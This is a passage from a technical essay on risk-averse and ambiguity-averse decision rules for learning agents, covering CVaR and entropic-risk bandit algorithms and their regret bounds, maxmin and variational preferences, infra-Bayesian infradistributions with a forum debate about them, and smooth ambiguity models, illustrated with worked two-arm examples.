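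Cassel and colleagues instead apply the measure to the agent's whole sequence of rewards. The best choice may then depend on past rewards, even for an agent that knows every arm's law. For example, over two rounds, CVaR at 0.5 is the lower of the two rewards. After earning 1 from R, the agent should play R again, because the expected minimum is 0.6 with R and 0.5 with S. After earning 0.5 from S, it should stay with S, because the expected minimum is 0.5 with S and 0.3 with R. Cassel and colleagues prove that playing a single arm throughout is still optimal in the long run under two conditions. The first, stability, requires that the measure vary continuously over mixtures of the arms' laws and that each arm's observed frequencies converge to its law, both under the same distance. The second, quasiconvexity, requires that a random mixture of arms is never worth more than the best arm in it.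 CVaR, entropic risk and mean-variance all satisfy the second condition, and they satisfy the first if the tails of the rewards are light enough. Cassel and colleagues divide regret by the number of rounds, so their (ln N)/N corresponds to ln N here. The two notions of regret can also grow at different rates. For mean-variance applied to the whole sequence, Chang and colleagues cite a worst-case lower bound of order N^(2/3), well above the usual √N for bandit problems.

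### An optimistic index for CVaR

CVaR-UCB, which Tamkin and colleagues published in 2019, applies the optimism of UCB to CVaR. The algorithm estimates each arm's full reward distribution, shifts the estimate in the arm's favour as far as the data allow, and takes the CVaR of the result. The steps for an arm that the agent has played t times are as follows.

1. Compute the empirical distribution function F̂(x), which is the share of the t rewards that are at most x.
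2. Put a band of half-width ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2t)) around it. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) explains, the true distribution function lies inside this band at every x at once with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Take the lower edge of the band, F̂ − ε, as if it were the true distribution function. This moves probability ε from the lowest observed rewards to the highest possible reward.
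4. Compute the CVaR of this shifted law. This is the arm's index, and the agent plays the arm with the highest one.

The designer still has to choose δ. *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2021) uses ε = √(3 ln n / (2t)) in round n, which corresponds to δ = 2/n³. An arm may have been played any number of times up to n, so the chance that its band is wrong in round n is at most 2/n². These chances add up to less than 3.3 over any number of rounds, so wrong bands add only a constant to the regret.

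Suppose that R has paid in 60% of its t plays. Its estimated law has probability 0.4 at zero, and step 3 reduces this to 0.4 − ε. With α = 0.5,

index of R = [0.5 − (0.4 − ε)] / 0.5 = 0.2 + 2ε.

All the observed rewards of S are 0.5. Moving some probability from 0.5 to 1 doesn't change the worst half of cases, so the index of S is exactly 0.5 once ε is at most 0.5. The agent therefore keeps going back to R until ε drops to 0.15, where the index of R, 0.2 + 2ε, falls to 0.5. That takes about 614 plays of R over ten thousand rounds and about 921 over a million.

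The index combines caution about outcomes, reflected in the 0.2, with optimism about their distribution, reflected in the 2ε. Only the 2ε shrinks as data arrive.

The 2 in 2ε is 1/α, because an error of ε in the distribution function misplaces at most a share ε of all cases, while CVaR averages over only a share α. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) gives a short proof, which bounds the change in CVaR by 1/α times the area between the two distribution functions, and that area by ε times the range of rewards. CVaR is also the lowest mean obtainable by reweighting the reward distribution with weights of at most 1/α, which leads to the same factor. At α = 0.05, the same band leaves up to twenty times as much uncertainty about the CVaR as about the mean.

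A simpler design computes the CVaR of the observed rewards and adds a worst-case bonus. Cassel and colleagues' algorithm U-UCB does this and works for many risk measures. The bonus doesn't depend on the reward values, so S would get one even though its reward has never varied. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) reports that CVaR-UCB outperformed U-UCB by an order of magnitude in the experiments of Tamkin and colleagues.

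### How often the agent plays a bad arm

An arm whose CVaR is Δ below the best one loses its turn once its bonus is smaller than Δ, so the agent plays it a number of times of order ln N / (α²Δ²). Chang and colleagues list the bounds for four earlier CVaR algorithms, and all four have this form. The one for CVaR-UCB, with rewards between 0 and U, is

4U² ln(√2 N) / (α²Δ²) + 3 plays.

For R, this comes to about 1,700 plays in ten thousand rounds and 2,500 in a million. These numbers are larger than the 614 and 921 above because the proof also has to cover runs in which R looks better than it is. Each play adds 0.3 to the risk regret, so the total is at most about 510 in ten thousand rounds and 760 in a million.

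Such a bound depends on Δ, which the designer doesn't know in advance. Arms with a small gap are hard to rule out but add little regret per play. The regret is largest when the gap is of order √(K ln N / N)/α, which gives a bound of order √(KN ln N)/α that holds for any gaps.

Logarithmic growth is unavoidable for any algorithm that performs well on every problem in its class. To stop playing R, the agent has to rule out every law under which R would be the best arm, and the hardest one to rule out is the one most similar to R's true law. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this similarity. For a true law ν and an alternative ν′, it is

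KL(ν, ν′) = E_ν[ ln( ν(X) / ν′(X) ) ],

the average evidence that one reward drawn from ν provides against ν′. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (2020) defines the relevant minimum as

K_inf(ν, c) = inf { KL(ν, ν′) : CVaR_α(ν′) ≥ c },

where c is the CVaR of the best arm and ν′ ranges over the laws that the designer considers possible. In the limit of large N, the agent has to play the arm at least ln N / K_inf times. The ln N is the amount of evidence it needs. With less, the chance of wrongly dismissing the best arm would be larger than about 1/N, and such a mistake can cost the agent most of the N rounds.

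The closest distribution that would make R as good as S pays nothing in 25% of rounds instead of 40%. The divergence is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.75), or about 0.054, so the agent must play R at least 18.5 ln N times. That is about 170 plays in ten thousand rounds and 255 in a million, a tenth of what the bound for CVaR-UCB allows.

Thompson sampling, which uses random draws instead of a bonus, can close this gap. For each arm, the agent draws a random law from those that fit the arm's data and computes its CVaR. It then plays the arm with the highest value. Draws for an arm with few observations vary widely, so its CVaR is sometimes the highest and the agent tries it again. The 2020 paper on CVaR bandits proves that two versions match the lower bound. M-CVTS does so when rewards take finitely many known values, as they do for R and S, and B-CVTS does so when rewards are continuous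 and bounded with a known upper limit. CVaR-UCB still has practical advantages because it can update its CVaR estimates incrementally, whereas B-CVTS has to maintain and sample from a distribution over laws, and because it can handle rewards bounded on only one side.

Chang and Tan (2021), in *A Unifying Theory of Thompson Sampling for Continuous Risk-Averse Bandits*, extend the proof for finitely many reward values to other risk measures that vary continuously with the reward distribution. For entropic risk and mean-variance, their result covers arms with two possible rewards. Value-at-risk, the reward that marks off the worst fraction α of outcomes, can jump from one reward to another after a small change in probabilities, so their theorem doesn't apply to it.

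The lower bound also suggests that 1/α² overstates how much a small α increases regret. Suppose α is 1%, and one arm gives a reward of 0 with probability 1/200 while the other does so with probability 1/250. Both give 1 otherwise, so their CVaRs are 0.5 and 0.6. Over a million rounds, the bound for CVaR-UCB allows 57 million plays of the worse arm, which is more than the number of rounds and so rules nothing out. The lower bound is about 119,000 plays. In this example it grows like 1/α, because only a fraction α of plays give information about the tail and the agent needs proportionally more of them. A designer who wants a small α should calculate the bound for their own problem, since a logarithmic bound can still be too large to be useful.

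Mean-variance doesn't have this problem, because the agent estimates it from the sample mean and sample variance, and every reward contributes to both. Tan and colleagues' confidence bound has one term for the error in each estimate. The variance term shrinks more slowly for large errors, because squaring the rewards makes extreme values more extreme.

### Exponential factors in entropic risk

An entropic agent has to estimate the average of exp(−βX), which very rare rewards can dominate. Suppose β = 1 and an arm pays 0 with probability e⁻¹⁰ (about once in 22,000 rounds) and 10 otherwise. The zero payoff lowers the mean by less than 0.0005, but it contributes as much to the average of exp(−X) as all the payoffs of 10 together, so the arm's entropic value falls from 10 to 10 − ln 2, or about 9.31. Until the agent has played the arm tens of thousands of times, it can't tell whether the arm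 is better than one that always pays 9.6. In general, the number of plays needed can grow like exp(β × range of rewards). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 1, this factor is only about 2.7.

A better algorithm can't remove this factor, because the lower bound contains it too. For the arm worth 9.31 and the rival worth 9.6, the divergence calculation gives about 109,000 × ln N plays. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) presents a UCB algorithm for entropic bandits with a proof that it is asymptotically optimal, meaning it reaches the lower bound for large N but doesn't reduce it.

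With a related measure, entropic value-at-risk, the designer doesn't have to choose β. The designer sets a tail fraction α, and the value of a reward X is the highest value of Ent_β(X) + (ln α)/β over all positive β, so a change of units doesn't affect the ranking. Ahmadipour and Garivier (2025), in *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits*, study how many plays an agent needs to identify the best arm under this measure with a given confidence, for any rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm matches their lower bound as the permitted chance of error goes to zero, but it has to solve a complex optimization problem.

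The exponential factor matters more when an agent takes many steps, because it then depends on the range of the total reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and discount factor γ, the total can reach 1/(1 − γ). Mortensen and Talebi, who apply entropic risk at every step and let the agent query a simulator, proved that the number of samples must grow at least as fast as e^(β/(1−γ)). Their own algorithm has a guarantee of order e^(2β/(1−γ)). For β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the two factors are about 22,000 and 485 million.

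Two papers from 2026 remove the extra 2 from the exponent. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, do so by analysing the same algorithm more carefully, which leaves only a gap that is polynomial in 1/(1 − γ). Essakine and Vernade study episodes of fixed length without a simulator and prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors when the required accuracy is high. Their exponent is β times G, the largest total reward possible in one episode. G can be much smaller than the number of steps if rewards are sparse. (In their notation, a negative β is the risk-averse case.)

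A simplified calculation shows where the extra 2 comes from. Let Z be the average of exp(−βX), where the total reward X lies between 0 and G. The entropic value is then −(1/β) ln Z, and Z may be as small as e^(−βG). A small error in Z changes ln Z by about that error divided by Z. If we assume that t samples leave an error of 1/√t whatever Z is, the number of samples needed grows like 1/Z², which is e^(2βG) at the smallest Z. But exp(−βX) is never above 1, so its variance is at most Z and the error is only about √(Z/t). The number of samples needed then grows like 1/Z, which is e^(βG) at the smallest Z. The improvement from 1/α² to 1/α for CVaR is of the same kind.

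The exponential factor remains when the agent learns from a fixed dataset. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, prove upper and lower bounds for this case that both grow like e^(β/(1−γ)) when the required accuracy is high. Their algorithm uses pessimistic estimates instead of optimistic ones, because optimism helps only if the agent can test its estimates by collecting more data.

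These results limit how large β can be in practice. At γ = 0.99, the factor is already 22,000 for β = 0.1, and it is about 10⁴³ for β = 1 in the worst case. Real problems may be easier if the best policy doesn't depend on a rare disaster, but a designer who already knew that would have less need for a risk measure.

### Conditions to look for in the theorem

All of these guarantees restrict the tails of the rewards. Some proofs require a known upper limit, and others require sub-Gaussian tails, which means that extreme rewards are no more likely than under some normal distribution. Cassel and colleagues require the square of the reward to be sub-Gaussian for mean-variance, and exp(−βX) to be sub-Gaussian for entropic risk. Normally distributed rewards, the most common textbook example, meet neither condition, so their theorem doesn't cover them under these two measures, though it does under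 CVaR.

The draws from each arm also have to be independent. If a market condition lasts ten rounds and the arm's reward stays the same throughout, 600 plays provide only about 60 separate observations. The band in step 2 would then be too narrow by a factor of about three, and the agent could dismiss the best arm too early.

The designer has to fix α or β before the agent starts. The band for CVaR covers the whole distribution function, so it remains valid for any α the designer picks later. The regret bound applies only to the original α, because it counts plays of arms that are inferior at that α. Between R and S, the better arm changes at α = 0.8. If the designer raises α from 0.5 to 0.9 after a million rounds, almost all of the agent's earlier plays will have been of the arm that is worse at 0.9.

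Finally, each arm must keep the same law throughout. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* calls the distribution in its confidence band "fixed but unknown", and every bandit bound above uses "unknown" in this sense. In the terms used earlier, each hypothesis is precise. As the agent learns which hypothesis is true, its uncertainty about the law disappears, but its caution about outcomes remains as long as α or β stays the same. If the law can change between rounds, F̂ estimates an average of past laws, and the band's guarantee doesn't cover the next reward.

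## Worst-case and penalized expectations, and when they are risk measures in another form

A risk measure uses one law for each arm. If several laws are possible, the agent also needs a rule for combining them. The two standard rules, maxmin and variational preferences, both take a minimum over laws. CVaR and entropic risk can also be written as a minimum over laws, so finding one in an agent's code doesn't show whether the agent is cautious about which law is true.

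### The axioms behind maxmin

Economists justify such rules with representation theorems. As Hill explains, such a theorem lists conditions on preferences, called axioms, that hold exactly when some utility function and some set of laws reproduce the preferences under the rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved the theorem for maxmin in 1989. In their framework, an act gives the agent a lottery with known odds in each state of the world, and the agent values each lottery at its expected utility. A half-and-half mixture of two acts therefore has the average of their utilities in each state.

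Expected utility theory extends the independence axiom from the Allais problem to all such mixtures, so an agent that is indifferent between acts f and g must stay indifferent when both are mixed with any third act h in the same proportion. The Ellsberg choices violate this axiom. If the prize has a utility of 1, the earlier maxmin agent, which allows any probability of red in [0.3, 0.7], values a bet on either colour from the unknown urn at 0.3 and is indifferent between the two bets. Mixing the red bet equally with the black bet gives a utility of 0.5 whichever colour is drawn. Mixing the black bet with itself leaves its value at 0.3, so the agent now strictly prefers the mixture that contains the red bet.

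Gilboa and Schmeidler keep a weaker axiom, certainty independence, which requires independence only when h is constant, meaning that it has the same utility in every state. Mixing in a constant can't offset the bad states of f or g, so it hedges neither. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which an agent that is indifferent between two acts must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Hill states this axiom for bets on two events that can't both happen. An agent that is indifferent between the two bets must be at least as happy with a single bet that gives half as much utility if either event occurs. The other axioms, such as a complete and transitive ranking, are also part of expected utility theory.

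A designer could instead keep independence and give up the complete ranking. Under the unanimity rule, the agent prefers one act to another only if it has higher expected utility under every law in the set. Gilboa and Marinacci see a similar idea in Pascal's wager, where an infinite reward makes the pious life better for every positive probability that God exists. For the two urns, which one is better depends on which law from 0.3 to 0.7 is used, so the rule doesn't rank them. A program still has to choose, so the designer would need a second rule for those cases.

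People are not always uncertainty averse either. Hill reports that with ten possible colours instead of two, they tend to prefer the unknown urn. A rule that mixes the worst case with the best case can produce both choices. Suppose the agent treats every composition as possible and puts a weight of 0.8 on the worst case and 0.2 on the best. It then values any bet on the unknown urn at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is less than the known urn's 0.5 with two colours but more than its 0.1 with ten. The mixed rule may suit an agent that has to imitate a client's choices, but it doesn't suit a designer who wants a guaranteed minimum, because part of the value it assigns comes from a best case that may never happen.

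### From a set to a penalty

A credal set has a hard edge. A law just inside it can determine the agent's choice, and a law just outside it counts for nothing. In 2006, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini published a model without this edge, in which the value of an act f is

V(f) = min over Q of { E_Q[u(f)] + c(Q) }.

The penalty c(Q) is zero for at least one law and may be infinite for others. Maxmin is the special case where the penalty is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it.

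Kosoy treats the maxmin rule as a zero-sum game in which the agent chooses an arm and an adversary chooses the law from the permitted set. In the variational version, the adversary may choose any law Q, but c(Q) is added to the agent's payoff.

The axiom behind the penalty is weaker than certainty independence. If the agent prefers f to g when both are mixed with a constant, it must keep that preference when a different constant is mixed in at the same proportion. The preference may reverse if the proportion changes, which certainty independence forbids.

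A low penalty on a law, like the law's inclusion in the set, can reflect either evidence for the law or the designer's wish for a more careful agent. Hill points out that this matters in public decisions such as climate policy, where experts are supposed to supply the facts and society the values. If the experts report a set of laws chosen partly out of caution, they have made part of society's decision for it.

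A designer can keep the two apart by building the set with a statistical procedure. Gilboa and Marinacci note that economists do this in their empirical work when they report a confidence interval for an unknown parameter without assigning it a probability. The designer still has to choose the confidence level, but can record that choice separately from the data.

### CVaR as a worst case

For CVaR, let P be the law that the agent takes to be correct, the *reference law*. Then

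CVaR_α(X) = min { E_Q[X] : no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely under Q as under P }.

Each Q is a reweighting of P. A short argument connects this formula with the earlier one, in which CVaR is a maximum over thresholds ξ. For every permitted Q and every ξ,

E_Q[X] ≥ ξ − E_Q[(ξ − X)⁺] ≥ ξ − (1/α) E_P[(ξ − X)⁺].

The left inequality holds because X is never below ξ − (ξ − X)⁺, and the right one because of the limit on the weights. CVaR is the highest value of the last expression, so no permitted law has a lower expected reward than CVaR. Equality holds for the law that multiplies the probability of the worst fraction α of cases by 1/α and gives all other cases probability zero.

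Arm R pays 1 with probability 0.6 under the reference law. At α = 0.5, a permitted law can at most double the probability of failure, from 0.4 to 0.8, and can raise the probability of success to 1. The set therefore contains every success probability in [0.2, 1], and the lowest expected reward is 0.2, which equals the CVaR found earlier.

### Entropic risk as a penalized worst case

Entropic risk has a variational form, with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

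Ent_β(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/β) KL(Q, P) }.

Laws that are easy to tell apart from the reference law carry a high penalty.

| Success probability under Q | Expected reward | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.520 |
| 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.121 | 0.477 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.335 | 0.535 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.916 |

The minimum is at 0.356, where the sum equals the certainty equivalent of 0.477. To find this law in general, multiply each probability under P by exp(−βx), where x is the reward, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Call the result Q*. Writing out the definitions gives, for every Q,

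E_Q[X] + (1/β) KL(Q, P) = Ent_β(X) + (1/β) KL(Q, Q*).

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two laws are equal, so the left side is lowest at Q = Q*.

The same identity guarantees that if the true law is Q rather than P, the expected reward is still at least Ent_β(X) − KL(Q, P)/β. If an agent believes R succeeds 60% of the time but the true rate is 50%, its expected reward from R is at least 0.477 − 0.020, or about 0.457. This guarantee weakens as the error grows. The CVaR guarantee for R stays at 0.2 for every success probability in [0.2, 1], and CVaR gives no guarantee when the success probability is below 0.2.

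Entropic risk can also violate certainty independence. With β = 1, the agent values R at 0.477, so it prefers a sure 0.48. Mixing each option half and half with a constant 0 halves all the utilities. The sure amount is then worth 0.24 and the halved R is worth 0.269, so the agent now prefers the mixture with R. Mixing with a constant 1 instead adds 0.5 to both of these values, which leaves the preference unchanged. The preference depends only on the mixing proportion and not on the constant, as the variational axiom requires.

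This is the sensitivity to units from the bandit problem in another form. CVaR doesn't have it because a worst case over a fixed set scales with the rewards, whereas a fixed penalty does not. Entropic value-at-risk avoids it too, because it replaces the penalty with a fixed set and takes the lowest expected reward over all laws Q with KL(Q, P) ≤ ln(1/α). For R at α = 0.5, this set includes success probabilities as low as about 0.05, so the measure is much more cautious than CVaR at the same level.

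Mean-variance has no penalized worst-case form, because some of the probabilities would have to be negative. Subtracting the full variance gave the earlier arm, which pays 1 in 90% of rounds and 3 in the rest, a value of 0.84. The equivalent worst case puts a weight of 1.26 on the reward of 1 and −0.26 on the reward of 3, with a penalty of 0.36. The negative weight means that increasing the reward of 3 lowers the arm's value, which is why mean-variance can reject an arm that is never worse than its rival. A risk measure can have the penalized form only if it is concave, raising a reward never lowers its value, and adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to its value.

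### What law-invariance rules out

A maxmin agent with success probabilities in [0.4, 0.8] values R at 0.4. A CVaR agent at α = 2/3 with a reference probability of 0.6 also values R at 0.4, because its set of success probabilities is [0.4, 0.9]. No experiment with R and sure payments can tell the two agents apart. We can add a third arm, T, a certified lottery machine that pays 1 in exactly 60% of rounds.

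| Arm | What the agent knows | Maxmin | CVaR, α = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Success probability between 0.4 and 0.8 (reference 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| T | Success probability exactly 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| S | Always pays 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The maxmin agent plays T and the CVaR agent plays S. The CVaR agent computes its set from the reference law. R and T have the same distribution under that law, so the agent must value them equally, as must any law-invariant rule. In the two-urn problem, CVaR at 80% with an even prior lets the probability of red range from 0.375 to 0.625 in both the known and unknown urns. An Ellsberg agent needs a wide set for the unknown urn and a single point for the known one, but it can't compute that difference from the reference law.

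Marinacci proved in 2002 that, under mild conditions, a maxmin agent with more than one law in its credal set cannot be law-invariant (economists say "probabilistically sophisticated") and still evaluate bets on the known urn by their known probabilities. Suppose that the agent is law-invariant, that the reference law can divide any event into parts of any smaller probability, and that all laws in the set agree on the probability of at least one event whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Then the set contains just one law, and the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility.

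The reason is easy to see when the agreed probability is one half and the reference law is in the set.

1. The agent values a bet of 1 on the agreed event at 0.5. By law-invariance, it also values a bet on any other event with reference probability one half at 0.5, so no law in the set gives such an event less than one half.
2. The complement of such an event also has reference probability one half, so no law gives the event more than one half either. All laws therefore agree on every event of this kind.
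3. Take two events that can't both happen and have equal reference probabilities. Add to each the same third event, disjoint from both, which brings its total to one half. Every law gives the two totals the same probability, so it also gives the original two events the same probability.
4. Divide all the possibilities into n parts with equal reference probability. Every law must give each part 1/n. This holds for every n, so every law in the set equals the reference law.

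A designer can use the theorem to test where a credal set's caution comes from. When α is below 1, the laws in the set behind CVaR disagree on the probability of every event that is neither certain nor impossible. Even for a fair coin, their probabilities span an interval around one half. If all the laws in a credal set agree on the coin but disagree on something else, the caution can't come from a law-invariant risk measure. The test needs a model that includes a coin, because a model of R alone has no event with known odds to check.

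Under the entropic formula, whether an agent counts as risk averse or ambiguity averse can depend on which bets are included. Macroeconomists call the penalized version *multiplier preferences*, after work by Hansen and Sargent on policies that hold up when the model is slightly wrong. Strzalecki showed in 2011 that adding Savage's sure-thing principle to the variational axioms gives exactly this family. If every bet pays a fixed amount in each state, a multiplier agent makes the same choices as an expected utility maximizer with a more concave utility function. An observer then can't tell from the choices whether the agent distrusts its reference law or simply dislikes risk.

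Lotteries with known odds can separate the two explanations. If an engineer applies the entropic formula to the overall distribution of reward, with β = 1 and a prize of 1, both urns are worth −ln(0.5 + 0.5e⁻¹), or about 0.380. Suppose the engineer instead averages over the known urn first and applies the penalty only to the colour of the ball from the unknown urn. The unknown urn is still worth 0.380, but the known one is now worth 0.5, so the agent shows the Ellsberg pattern. Both programs contain the same logarithm and the same β, so to classify them a reader has to check which random draws fall inside the penalized expectation.

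In another 2011 paper, Strzalecki extended Marinacci's result to variational preferences, which replace the set with a penalty. He found that a law-invariant agent with these preferences must again maximize expected utility if independence holds for bets on at least one suitable event.

### Infradistributions

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses infradistributions, a more general object that covers both the set and the penalty. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, infradistributions generalize credal sets, which generalize probability distributions.

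The motivation comes from environments too complicated for any hypothesis the agent can compute. Diffractor and Vanessa point out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that a powerful agent is always in this position, because its environment includes the agent itself and possibly other agents that are more complex. (Diffractor is Appel's name on the forum where the two published it.) On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described an agent's inability to fit inside its own hypothesis space as a special case of this problem. An agent in this position may still be able to learn that the environment has some property, for example that every second bit in a sequence is 0. The corresponding hypothesis is the credal set of all laws with that property.

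An infradistribution replaces each law in the set with a pair (m, b). Here m is a law multiplied by some non-negative scale, and b is a constant that is at least zero. The value of a reward X is

V(X) = min over (m, b) of { m(X) + b },

where m(X) is the scale times the expected reward under the law. The set must give a constant reward of 0 the value 0 and a constant reward of 1 the value 1. Diffractor and Vanessa added the scales and constants so that an agent can take in new observations without abandoning its earlier plan, but they already widen the range of possible preferences before any data arrive.

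| Scales | Constants | Value | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | All 0 | min E_Q[X] | Maxmin, CVaR, entropic value-at-risk |
| All 1 | Any | min { E_Q[X] + b } | Variational preferences, entropic risk |
| Any | All 0 | min { scale × E_Q[X] } | Kosoy's betting example, below |

The top row contains the *crisp* infradistributions, which are credal sets in another notation, so CVaR is crisp and entropic risk is not. If all the constants are zero, multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies the value by ten. If all the scales are 1, adding a fixed amount to the rewards adds the same amount to the value. A crisp infradistribution has both properties.

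Different sets of pairs can give the same value to every reward. For example, when rewards are non-negative, adding the pair (2Q, 0) to a set that already contains (Q, 0) never lowers the minimum. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore require a standard form in which any two distinct hypotheses lead to different behaviour in some relevant respect. An agent's choices can reveal at most this standard form, not the set its designer wrote down.

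### Does every risk-averse agent have a set of possible worlds?

This mathematics led to a disagreement in the comments on the introduction in 2021. Rohin Shah, who was summarizing the sequence for the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that anything forced an agent to assume the worst. He thought assuming the best might work equally well with suitable changes elsewhere. Risk aversion also seemed to him a poor reason to assume the worst, because risk-averse people don't literally plan for the worst case.

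Kosoy replied that the worst case is there to provide guarantees. If the true environment satisfies one of the agent's hypotheses and the agent can learn the class, then in the long run it earns at least the reward guaranteed under that hypothesis. The best case gives no such guarantee. If R has a mean in [0.4, 0.8], the agent can count on an expected reward of 0.4 but not 0.8. She also mentioned an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, nearly any guarantee a designer might want can be obtained by maximizing against some infra-Bayesian environment.

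Kosoy connected risk aversion to infradistributions through Legendre–Fenchel duality, which expresses concave functions as minima over linear ones. Under this duality, an infradistribution is equivalent to a concave rule for valuing rewards, and many risk-averse rules are concave. Appel thought one could interpret all risk aversion, subject to some technical conditions such as never valuing a higher reward less, as radical uncertainty about part of the environment combined with a worst-case assumption about that part.

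Shah accepted the mathematics but asked what in reality determines the set. He imagined a sequence in which a fair coin generates the even bits and another agent chooses the odd ones. You can't model the agent exactly, but you suspect that it slightly favours 1. A risk-averse bettor would make a small bet on 1, whereas someone with no idea how the agent chooses would never bet on the odd bits. The set may be unable to both describe the facts and encode a dislike of risk.

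Kosoy first replied that a crisp infradistribution, which represents a credal set, can't recommend Shah's small bet. Suppose you may bet any part of your money on a 1 at even odds, utility is linear in money, and the lowest probability of a 1 in your set is q. A stake of b then changes the worst-case value by b(2q − 1), which is linear in b, so you should bet either everything or nothing.

Other infradistributions can recommend a partial bet. In Kosoy's example there are two outcomes, 0 and 1, and the set consists of the measures 3δ₀ and δ₁ and their mixtures. δ₀ is the law that makes outcome 0 certain, and δ₁ does the same for outcome 1. You start with half a dollar and may bet at even odds. If you bet b on outcome 1, you end up with 1/2 − b after outcome 0 and 1/2 + b after outcome 1, so the value is

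min { 3(1/2 − b), 1/2 + b }.

The two terms are equal at b = 1/4, where both are 3/4. Betting nothing is worth only 1/2 and betting everything is worth 0, so the best bet is a quarter of a dollar.

Shah objected that this looked like finding a set to rationalize a choice already made, when the facts should determine the set and the set should determine the choice. Kosoy replied that a crisp infradistribution represents the factual claim that the true law is in the set. The agent gets its guarantee if the claim is true and none otherwise. Other infradistributions give a guarantee that varies with the true law, so she compared them to fuzzy properties, which a law can have to varying degrees. In her example, the best bet leaves you with 25 cents if outcome 0 is certain and 75 cents if outcome 1 is. The entropic guarantee also varies with the true law, shrinking as that law moves away from P.

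Appel answered the example of the bits differently. An agent normally has several hypotheses, one of which may leave the odd bits completely open while a more informative one makes some of them predictable. A learning agent would occasionally bet on those bits and stop if it kept losing. It would profit if the informative hypothesis were true and lose little otherwise. Shah acknowledged that he might not have fully absorbed the role of learning. Appel's answer works well for a long sequence of bets, but the agent still needs another way to choose the stake for a single bet.

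The best argument for Kosoy and Appel's position is that the duality is exact. For any one decision, the two descriptions lead to the same choice, and a designer who cares only about a performance guarantee can use whichever is easier to analyse. The guarantee also gives the set a practical meaning: the set describes which model errors the agent can tolerate and how much each one can lower its performance. Someone who chooses β because the reference law may be wrong, as Hansen and Sargent do, is expressing doubt about the world.

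Shah's objection is strongest when the agent has no such doubt. With a reference probability of 0.55 for a 1, β = 1 and half a dollar to bet, the entropic formula gives a best stake of about 10 cents on his odd bits, a small bet of the kind he had in mind. In the penalized form, the worst law at this stake makes the odd bit fair, at a penalty of 0.005. If the designer raises β to 10, the stake falls to about 1 cent and every penalty falls to a tenth, although nobody has learned anything about the other agent. Applied to the even bits, the same formula also allows for biased coins, even though the coin is fair by assumption. Ordinary risk aversion gives an even clearer case. Someone with utility √x who knows every probability exactly also has a concave rule, and duality gives a set of scaled measures for it. Each measure multiplies the known probabilities by the marginal utility of money at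 some level of reward, so none of them reflects uncertainty about the environment.

Appel's claim therefore seems right about which choices a rule can represent but misleading about what the agent is uncertain of. Duality produces a set for almost any cautious rule, so having one is no evidence of ambiguity. To answer Shah's question for a particular agent, the designer can ask what observation would remove a given law from the set. More plays of R would shrink a confidence interval for its mean. But after a million plays with a success rate of 60%, the set that represents CVaR at α = 0.5 would still be [0.2, 1], and only changing α would shrink it.

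## Smooth ambiguity models and what data do to ambiguity aversion

*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposed a model that, unlike maxmin and variational preferences, assigns probabilities to the laws. The agent is still cautious about which law is true. The model suits a learning agent because Bayes' rule can revise the probabilities after every observation.

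### Caution applied to averages

The smooth ambiguity model gives an action f the value

V(f) = sum over laws P of μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(f)]).

The agent computes the expected utility of f under each law, where the utility u is again the reward. It then applies an increasing function φ to each result and averages the transformed values using the weights μ, which are its probabilities for the laws. This average is V(f), and applying the inverse of φ converts it back into units of utility.

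An agent with a concave φ dislikes spread in its expected reward across laws, much as a risk-averse agent, whose utility function is concave, dislikes spread in its reward. Klibanoff and colleagues derive φ by comparing the agent's attitude to lotteries with known odds and its attitude to bets on which law is true. If the agent is more risk-averse about the bets, φ is concave. They give the example of someone who puts a 20% chance on one expert being the best informed, but trusts this figure less than a 20% chance in a lottery and so acts on it more cautiously.

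When an action's expected reward varies little across laws, the agent lowers the action's value by about λ/2 times the variance of that expected reward, where λ = −φ″/φ′ measures ambiguity aversion. If φ is linear, λ is zero, and the agent maximizes expected utility under the weighted average of the laws. As λ grows without limit, the value approaches the lowest expected utility among the laws with positive weight, so Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as a limiting case. If φ(x) = −exp(−αx), λ is constant at α, and the value is the entropic formula applied to expected rewards instead of rewards.

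### An arm the agent never tries

Suppose arm K always pays 0.48. Arm U pays 1 with a fixed probability that is either 0.3 or 0.7, and the agent considers the two equally likely. With φ(x) = √x, arm U is worth

(½√0.3 + ½√0.7)² ≈ 0.479.

U's average success probability is 0.5, so the ambiguity discount is 0.021, just enough to put U below K. An agent that looks one round ahead and has to pick an arm outright plays K in every round, because playing K teaches it nothing about U. The earlier maxmin agent never tried R for the same reason. If U's true success rate is 70%, the agent loses 0.22 per round, or 220,000 over a million rounds.

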